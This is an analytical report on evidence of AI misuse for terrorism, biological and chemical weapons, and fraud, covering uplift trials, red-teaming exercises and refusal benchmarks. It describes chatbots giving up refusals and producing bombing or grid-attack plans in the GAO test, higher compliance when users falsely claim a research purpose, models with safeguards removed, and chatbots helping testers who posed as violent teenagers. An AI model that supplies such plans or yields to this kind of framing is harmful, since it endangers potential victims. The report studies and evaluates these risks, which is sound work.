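*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable hackers do, because hackers can switch to open-weight models or other providers. The Chinese-language hackers OpenAI identified were already asking ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, though OpenAI could not tell whether they did so.

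The security expert Bruce Schneier expected this problem to grow quickly. His *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) called threat reports a "brief window", because earlier models had not been good enough for such work and hackers would soon run their own models, where the companies couldn't see them. More than a year later, the companies were still catching state hackers on their hosted models, so the window has lasted longer than he expected. Hackers probably accept the risk of exposure because the hosted models are better. But nobody knows how many have already left, and the most careful ones likely left first.

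The trade in stolen API keys also makes offenders harder to identify. Activity on a stolen key appears under the name of an innocent customer, so investigators may overlook it at first or suspect the wrong person. Anthropic found that the hacktivist's campaign ran entirely on stolen keys for a month.

Outsiders cannot check most of what the companies do see. Many of the conversations in Anthropic's August 2025 report are simulations, which protects victims and avoids teaching other criminals but leaves readers unable to judge the originals. Outsiders also cannot check the companies' assurances, after the Boko Haram study, that their safeguards had improved. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons to prefer cases that they stopped, that make their models look powerful or that support their views on regulation, although admitting serious misuse can also embarrass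 them.

Independent researchers could reduce several of these problems if companies let them examine a random sample of banned accounts under supervision. They could report how often Claude or ChatGPT refused, how often the help worked and how skilled the users seemed, without publishing any conversations. The sample would still leave out hackers whom no company had caught.

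## What do controlled uplift studies find?

Evidence from real offenders has no comparison group without AI. Uplift studies create one by randomly assigning some volunteers to have access to AI and the rest to have only other resources, usually web search.

### How the experiment works

Random assignment evens out differences in skill and motivation only if the groups are large enough. Both groups attempt a proxy task, a harmless stand-in for the harmful one, such as producing a virus that causes no disease. A closer imitation would reveal more about the real risk but would also be more dangerous to carry out and publish.

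Researchers write down their main outcome before seeing any results, ideally in a public register. A study that tests 20 outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold will find one significant difference on average even if AI has no effect, so researchers who chose the main outcome afterwards could often present a chance difference as their main result. The people who score the results should not know which participants had AI.

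Uplift can be measured as the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, or as the first rate divided by the second. If 10 of 100 people succeed with web search and 15 of 100 with AI, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. Ratios can sound alarming when success is rare. If AI raises success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it triples the rate but adds only two successes per 1,000 attempts. Estimating extra harm requires the difference and the number of attempts. Neither measure counts people who would not have tried without AI.

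### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. About 81 per cent were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the web with AI tools blocked.

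Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people did so with the web alone and four with AI.

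| Task | Web only | Web and AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes (preliminary) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
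| Producing a virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (additional) | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The trial found no significant difference in the main outcome, but AI could still have had a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

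AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells. The P-value for all participants was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 79.7 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without it, and the P-value was 0.025. The researchers tested four secondary tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which weakens this result. A common correction would have required a P-value below 0.0125. Dropping people who attended less can also unbalance groups that started out equal. The AI group succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average, which also suggests some benefit.

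Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these comparisons largely count the same people repeatedly. A statistical model pooling all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had succeeded. The result is still probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit.

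The chat records help explain the uneven results. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Interviews with members of an armed group could mislead for the same reason. A fighter whose commanders kept him away from chatbots may overrate them because he never had to rely on one.

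### How many volunteers a trial needs

A study's power is its chance of finding a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that 18.8 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Biologists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. All of them greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

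For a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If 5 per cent succeed without AI and 20 per cent with it, n is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.0225, or about 72. A trial with about 75 people in each group therefore has 80 per cent power only if AI roughly quadruples the 5 per cent success rate. Detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 per cent with the same power would take about 430 people in each group, or 860 in total, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

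The trial's own power calculation, for its one-sided test, leads to a similar conclusion. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent.

A doubling would matter greatly if the harm were an epidemic. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on novices in a laboratory, but it does little to rule out a moderate one. Recruiting hundreds more people is expensive, so researchers may do better to choose tasks that more people can finish, or to preregister partial progress as the main outcome.

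### Why novices did better on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models of the same generation helped novices much more on computer-based ("in silico") tasks. The study gave 57 novices questions and exercises from eight benchmarks on biology relevant to weapons. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was about 5 per cent with the web alone and over 17 per cent with AI.

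The study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so when AI helps, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of success rates. An increase from 5 to 17 per cent makes novices about 3.4 times as accurate, which is still a large gain.

On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent, though they had at most 30 minutes for each question. To get a question right, people had to mark every statement in it correctly. Someone who guessed on four statements would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, so the novices without AI may have known almost nothing.

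This study had a weaker design than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered the questions for six of the eight benchmarks, alternating between working with and without AI. Much of the result therefore depends on how those ten people worked. The other 47 participants had scientific training and could program. The researchers assigned them at random, and each typically did one longer exercise.

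On one of the longer exercises, in virology, AI made no clear difference. People scored 53.4 per cent with it and 58.2 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the most important scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. If their explanation is right, AI helps a group less when it already has good manuals.

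People in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain why this study found so much more uplift than the laboratory trial. The small number of successes in the laboratory does not fully explain the gap either, because a 3.4-fold gain is above the upper limit of 2.62 for the core tasks.

The most likely explanation is that a benchmark question requires only a written answer, while a laboratory task also requires practical work. A novice can copy a correct answer without understanding it, but growing cells takes clean technique and the ability to see when something has gone wrong. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3 per cent. Benchmarks like this mostly measure the model's knowledge, some of which novices fail to use. Together, the two studies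 suggest that mid-2025 models removed many knowledge obstacles but few practical ones.

### Trials that end with a written plan

An exercise RAND published in 2024 tested planning, a step between answering questions and working in a laboratory. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

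Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger study with 527 non-experts and an unreleased model. Each person received a profile of an imaginary attacker and planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had only the web, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan with the web and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

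The researchers counted uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat of the study found no material uplift.

A test this strict prevents false alarms but can also miss real help. In the chemical scenarios, the model improved the practical parts of existing plans, such as avoiding detection, but not the science. This did not count as material uplift, although a group like Boko Haram, which already has plans and wants better ones, might value such help.

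In all four areas, expert reviewers judged some of the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's, from 19 per cent of it in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry. Yet only one area showed material uplift. Good answers do not guarantee better plans, perhaps because people don't use them well or can find enough on the web. A better plan may also fail in practice. Nobody carried out these plans, and in the laboratory trial many people failed even with good equipment and weeks to practise.

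### Cyberattacks and fraud

Randomised trials of cyberattacks seem to be much rarer than biology trials, even though they should be easier to run. A volunteer can legally break into a practice network, the network can record success automatically, and the skills are almost the same as in a real attack. Biologists have no equally safe substitute for a dangerous virus.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed novices over time as they used AI agents to learn capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack practice systems to find hidden text. It found that the agents made it easier to get started by giving novices a structure to follow. But the novices would probably have improved with practice anyway, so the study is weak evidence of how much the agents helped.

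Companies often test a model without having novices use it. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon combined security questions and 40 capture-the-flag puzzles with studies by experts. Solving a puzzle shows that the model has an ability an attacker could use, but the score does not show how much faster the attacker would be or whether he would have used an existing tool instead.

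AI agents also make the usual uplift study design less suitable. In some of the 2026 attacks that Anthropic investigated, agents did nearly all the work, so a trial in which volunteers ask a chatbot for advice would measure an outdated kind of help. A more useful trial would give the same agent to people with different levels of skill and test whether the skilled ones achieve more. If beginners did just as well, far more people could now carry out such attacks, whereas if they did worse, agents would mainly help people who were already capable of them.

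The scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues did not measure uplift for scammers, so the most rigorous uplift estimates come from biology. Those estimates are a poor guide to fraud because a scammer can send thousands of messages and needs only a few to succeed, whereas someone making a virus has to get a long series of steps right.

### How volunteers differ from malicious users

Some differences between volunteers and real attackers lead a trial to understate risk. Volunteers are paid to attend, and they stop when the study ends. Those in the laboratory trial were diligent, attending 37 of 39 sessions on average, but a committed group could keep trying for years. Boko Haram reportedly continued its motorcycle jumps after many riders had died. Extra time might not increase uplift, though, because people without AI could also use that time to catch up. AI that mainly saves time matters most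 to an attacker who expects the police to find him soon.

Volunteers in the laboratory trial also had to work alone and could not email anyone for advice. In a real group, one member might have the practical skill that a chatbot cannot teach, while the chatbot supplies the knowledge that member lacks. Researchers who recruit only novices will miss such combinations. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. Scientists are much better than undergraduates at spotting a wrong answer. However, a group with its own expert may need AI less, so teamwork could raise the chance of success while reducing the uplift from AI.

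Other differences make a trial overstate risk. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine them into one continuous process. Malicious users would have to find a place to work, buy equipment without attracting attention and keep everything secret. Fear of arrest may make them ask vague questions, avoid chatbots that keep records or give up, whereas volunteers can ask whatever they like. Volunteers are also better educated than many offenders, and the researchers had taught them to use AI.

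The effect of safeguards depends on which models a malicious user can get. A trial without safety filters overstates what that user could obtain from a well-protected chatbot, but may be about right for an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards in place, and 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. The researchers inferred this from what participants wrote, and some may not have mentioned a refusal, so the figure may overstate how easily they did so. Tests designed to provoke refusals are a better measure of how well safeguards work.

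The models' age is probably the most important reason the 2025 trials understate risk today. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people have more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their finding about practical skill may hold longer than their finding about wrong DNA sequences, since a model can become much more accurate without making anyone better at handling cells.

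### How developers use the results

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies, listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

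According to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The groups were small, so the true ratio could be quite different. Anthropic did not need a precise figure, though, because it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards on the grounds that it could not rule out dangerous uplift, according to a summary of the model's *System card*.

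This is a sensible way to use a small trial, because adding unnecessary safeguards usually does less harm than leaving them out when a model is dangerous. Removing safeguards because a small trial found no significant difference would be much less sensible, since the power calculation shows that such a trial can easily miss a doubling of the success rate.

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for help with existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). Its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included a trial, again on paper and not in a laboratory, in which people wrote a virology protocol (a set of laboratory instructions). Average scores rose 2.5-fold, from 0.27 without the model to 0.68 with it, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the assessment.

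In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that "limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise". The company released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5.

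Trials with novices are of little use in judging whether a model meets the CB-2 threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, explains that the threshold concerns a well-resourced team replacing extremely specialised expertise. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from experts who work with the model and judge what it contributes. Very few people have this expertise, so a randomised trial with hundreds of them is hardly possible, and the decision depends more on judgement.

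A model below the CB-2 threshold can still provide serious uplift. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5 called its decision on CB-2 much less clear than for previous models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of the threshold for new weapons, so decisions from before and after the update may not be directly comparable.

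In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable because Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 rested partly on its similarity to an earlier model, and that argument fails when a new model is very different. Anthropic also limits access to Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

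Large trials are also too slow to keep up with model releases. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published almost six months later, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only ten weeks apart. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on uplift studies, and they describe emerging remedies, including shared libraries of standard tasks. Researchers could use such a library to start a new trial sooner and compare its results with earlier ones, although volunteers would still need weeks to learn to grow cells.

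## What do red-teaming and benchmark tests find?

Red-teaming and benchmark tests end once the chatbot has answered, whereas volunteers in an uplift study have to use the answer. The tests therefore measure what a model will say but not what a person then does. They are quicker and cheaper than uplift studies, so testers can compare dozens of models and test again when new ones come out.

### How testers question a model

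Expert red-teamers can change their approach as they go, and specialists then judge whether the answers are correct. Benchmarks use the same prompts for every model, so the results can be compared, but testers usually don't follow up when a model refuses. Other researchers pose as a dangerous user, such as a boy who wants revenge on his school, to see whether a chatbot recognises the danger.

An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes expert red-teaming by the company Alice. Its chemistry and biology specialists counted an answer as a failure only if it was highly unsafe and detailed enough to act on. In one session, which produced a 54-page record, a model gave detailed help with every stage of acquiring and using dangerous biological material. The help built up over the session, so a benchmark that scores single answers could easily have missed it. But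 Alice's specialists knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, so the result doesn't show that a beginner would have got as far.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) combined red-teaming with role-play in its investigation of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which Juelich cites. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a covert test of common AI platforms. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the investigators chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each one to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that all four refused at first, but each produced a plan within 12 hours. GAO did not publish how its investigators got past the refusals.

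The test shows that determined people could get such plans from all four chatbots in spring 2026. It does not show how often they would succeed or which chatbot is safest, because GAO tested each chatbot with only one scenario. The companies objected that GAO had no control group using a search engine, and said they had since strengthened their safeguards. The test cannot measure uplift without a control group, but the safeguards should still have stopped the chatbots from writing the plans. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid American account, which it considers less risky. But Boko Haram members also had paid subscriptions, and software that hid their location.

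### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a much broader test, with nearly 2,500 graded responses from 27 models. The organisation, which also keeps the tracker of attacks linked to AI, has listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and this pilot covered 26 of them. The testers sent each prompt once, in English, without a jailbreak.

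The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses (32 per cent, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. If none of the full refusals contained useful help, about three-quarters of the other responses did (32 of the remaining 43 per cent).

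Tech Against Terrorism compared the model with web search by having software run equivalent searches and gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. It then graded how much the model's answer added to those results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, graders also need to check the answer's accuracy.

This benchmark measures "uplift" by comparing two texts, whereas a trial compares two groups of people. The result depends on what the graders considered meaningful and on how well the software searched, since a poor search would make every model look more useful. Tech Against Terrorism wrote the prompts, did the grading and wants developers to adopt tests like this one. The result would be more convincing if outside experts regraded a sample without knowing which text came from a model.

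The testers also changed the stated purpose of a request while keeping its technical content the same. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user admitted a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be doing research. Developers want to help real researchers, so some difference is reasonable, but a malicious user can falsely claim to be one.

How much this matters depends on what offenders tell chatbots. If nine in ten claimed to be researchers and the rest admitted their purpose, the models would comply with about 40 per cent of these requests. If the proportions were reversed, the figure would be about 20 per cent. Real offenders do not always lie. Chail, for example, told his chatbot that he was an assassin. AI companies could estimate the true proportions from the accounts they have banned.

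Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about planning and hiding from the authorities, which are among the uses former Boko Haram members described most often.

A low refusal rate is harder to interpret for planning than for explosives, because many planning questions have innocent uses. All the benchmark's prompts are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To detect excessive refusal, testers need to add similar questions from people with ordinary reasons to ask.

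Tech Against Terrorism ranks Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The ranking is based on an average of only about 90 responses per model, so small differences between models ranked next to each other could easily be due to chance.

### Are the figures a lower bound?

Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a "deliberately conservative floor" and says the real-world risk is higher. Its best argument is that real users can ask again. If each attempt independently has a chance p of getting a useful answer, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.32 and five attempts, that is about 85 per cent.

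Attempts on the same request are not independent, however. If the models always answered the same 32 per cent of requests and never answered the others, repeating a request would achieve nothing. The Reuters reporters sometimes got an answer minutes after a refusal, so retrying probably helps, but less than it would if attempts were independent. Rewording a request or changing its stated purpose would help too. Retries would therefore raise the 32 per cent, but nobody can calculate the increase from single prompts.

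Twenty-three of the 27 models were open-weight, whereas Boko Haram members and scam workers mostly described using hosted chatbots. An average that weights every model equally therefore doesn't estimate what these users would have got.

Two of the open-weight models were versions with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Leaving them out would lower the overall figure from 32 to about 27 per cent, assuming that all 27 models received the same number of prompts and that every answer from these two was useful. If some of those answers were useless, the drop would be smaller.

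But a malicious user can choose the most compliant model instead of an average one. The 32 per cent figure is far too low for someone able to run a model without safeguards, though it may be too high for a first attempt by someone who only has an account with one of the stricter chatbots.

The untested subjects could also change the result in either direction. Models refused at very different rates across the 26 subjects in the pilot, and nobody knows whether refusal rates for the other 125 or so would be closer to those for explosives or for knives. If many of the untested subjects concern propaganda, models might comply more often but give less dangerous help.

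The biggest gap in the argument is that people can have usable instructions and still fail at the task, as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed. The 32 per cent is probably a lower bound on how often a persistent user could get useful text from the models in the pilot, but not on how many people would succeed in an attack or how many more would succeed because of AI.

### Models without safeguards

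In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a larger test of more than 130 models, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

This standard is strict when a test includes hundreds of requests. A model that wrongly answers one in 500 requests about mass-casualty subjects would have about a 45 per cent chance of failing a test with 300 such requests. The standard makes sense for information that could kill many people, because one answer may be enough. But the three in five models that failed didn't necessarily help with most requests.

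Removing a model's safeguards lowered its safety score by much more than most models' scores differed from one another. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). Tech Against Terrorism also found more than 29,000 pages advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Even when an open-weight model scores high, its safeguards therefore offer little protection against someone who can download an altered copy.

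The scores don't measure how much damage these copies can do. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a willing answer from it may be less useful than a partial answer from a leading hosted model. Removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has, though someone could run an altered version online and sell access.

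Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence that terrorist groups used the models they tested. This is only weak evidence that groups avoid these models, because use on a private machine is hard to detect.

### Ten chatbots and a boy planning an attack

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested whether ten popular chatbots notice danger in a series of messages. They ran the tests in the United States and Ireland in December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings, and the messages contained hints such as racist language or a wish for revenge.

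On average, the ten chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12 per cent of cases. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100 per cent of responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent of its responses, so the other nine averaged about 5 per cent.

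Each chatbot gave 72 responses, according to the technology site Gizmodo, so Perplexity and Meta AI were only two responses apart. Claude refused to give usable help in 49 of its 72. When asked where to buy knives in Dublin, it refused and explained that the user had already asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and a map of a particular school.

Nobody would expect a chatbot to refuse the question about knives from a cook, so the test mostly measures whether chatbots connect a request with what the user said before. A school map counted as help even though a pupil could easily find one. This is one reason the figure of three-quarters cannot be compared with Tech Against Terrorism's figure of a third, which counted only answers that added something to what a web search would find.

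The design resembles some real cases quite closely. Ikner's questions about firearms followed messages about suicide, so ChatGPT had to connect the two to detect the danger. But the researchers' conversations were much shorter than some real ones. Security Management describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in 2025.

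### What happens in longer conversations

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, tested how chatbots respond to someone who is becoming more extreme. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) examined ten systems, including ordinary assistants, artificial companions and Arya, a chatbot from the far-right social network Gab.

*Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) describes a test in which two analysts talked to chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject, each analyst played a user who was curious, one who was already convinced and one who was thinking about harmful action. The analysts started with the same prompts, adapted their later questions to the chatbot's replies and stopped after ten exchanges. This produced 18 conversations with each system, or 180 responses.

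Arya gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180. The other nine systems gave roughly 54 in all, or about one in 30 of their responses, so Arya produced about three-quarters of the study's high-risk responses. Among the other systems, companions were riskier than general assistants because they more often accepted the user's views or offered emotional support without questioning those views.

The average risk score of these nine systems rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, on a scale from one to five. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation continues. But the analysts chose their questions as they went along, so they could also have asked more provocative ones towards the end. Scores hardly differed between curious users and those considering action, which suggests that the length of the conversation mattered more than how extreme the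 user was. Researchers could settle whether the safeguards weakened or the questions became more provocative by asking the same late question at the start of a new conversation.

The 180 responses are also not independent, because chatbots tended to keep the same attitude throughout a conversation. Ten responses from one conversation are closer to one observation than to ten, and each system had only two conversations for each subject and stage. Arya's responses were so extreme that a larger sample would very probably give a similar result, but smaller differences between systems are uncertain.

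Most of the high-risk responses reinforced harmful beliefs, especially conspiracy theories, rather than directly encouraging violence. ISD's study therefore concerns the type of influence that psychiatrists discussed after the Windsor Castle attack, which a benchmark of technical requests would not detect. But no real users took part, so the study can't show whether the responses would have made anyone more extreme, or whether Claude's consistent attempts to calm the conversation would have made anyone less extreme.

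Claude was among the safest systems in the Tech Against Terrorism, CCDH and ISD tests. Because these tests used different methods, one flawed design is unlikely to explain the result. But GAO's investigators got an attack plan from Claude. A model can do well on average over many requests and still do badly when measured by the best result a determined expert can get.

### How lifelike are the testers?

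Professional testers know more about language models than most offenders, can try methods from recent research, and do not fear the police. By contrast, Livelsberger asked ordinary questions before the Las Vegas explosion, and many forum members could not find a jailbreak that kept working. A tester who gets past the safeguards may therefore be using skills that an ordinary offender lacks.

Testers may know little about the people they imitate. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found that red-teaming paid too little attention to users, and that some risks to vulnerable people became visible only after a product's release. The study dealt mainly with ordinary users, but a tester who knows nothing about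 armed groups will probably find it at least as hard to imagine what a bomb-maker would ask as what an ordinary user would.

A tester can also stop after getting a convincing answer, while an offender has to act on the answer and may return to the chatbot when the attempt fails. Chatbots may add most at this stage, because a manual can't explain what went wrong in a particular attempt. Researchers could test this by giving people a harmless technical task, letting them fail, and measuring whether a chatbot helps them correct the mistake.

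A tester who asks a chatbot only once is least like a group with coaching. Boko Haram's AI units, for example, could turn to foreign trainers when a chatbot refused. If each of 20 members independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding a way to get an answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and that person can then teach the others. The chance is lower if the members all try the same method, but a good instructor could raise it again.

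Account bans also disrupt a group less than a lone user. One chatbot locked GAO's account only after providing the information. A lone user then has to open a new account, but a group with accounts at several companies can continue immediately. Testing one model at a time will not detect this difference.

### Designing tests from field evidence

Researchers could instead test a small team with a coach, a shared notebook and accounts with several companies. The team would work on agreed scenarios for two weeks and replace any account that a company closed. The companies would monitor accounts as usual, and their investigators would not know which ones belonged to the team.

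The most useful results would be how long the team took to get its first useful answer and how much time it lost to each ban. Clymer and colleagues' method requires measurements of such delays to estimate how much safeguards reduce risk. Adding a second team with only a search engine would answer the companies' main objection to the GAO test, provided the same experts judged both teams' work without knowing which had used AI.

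Testers could draw more realistic requests from court files and interviews. Many would concern vehicles, deliveries or equipment, and testers would mix them with the same questions from mechanics and delivery firms. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark, still in development, that takes a similar approach to radicalisation. Its designers base simulated messages on open-source research and ask a panel of experts to check them.

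Field evidence also shows how persistent simulated attackers should be. A test that allows five attempts per request might represent Livelsberger fairly well, but Van Rootselaar continued long past that point.

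## Where do the findings disagree, and why?

Studies of AI misuse often seem to contradict each other because they cover different people, tasks, models or dates, or measure different outcomes. Accounting for these differences resolves some of the conflicts, but not all.

### Do terrorists adopt AI slowly and mainly for propaganda?

Sceptics say that terrorist groups are cautious about new technology and have used AI mostly for propaganda. But Juelich's interviewees said that both Boko Haram factions had used chatbots for weapons, attack planning and reviews of past attacks, and that training began as early as 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out.

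The sceptical case starts from the view that terrorists are inventive with cheap, dependable tools but seldom work at the frontier of technology. Some scholars of terrorism use the term "affordance" for what a tool lets a particular user do, whether or not its designer intended it. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA made bombs using a cheap pocket timer designed to remind drivers about parking meters. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank, adds that a failed experiment can waste a group's money, embarrass it and expose its members to surveillance. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, so most groups already have methods that work. CSIS therefore expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

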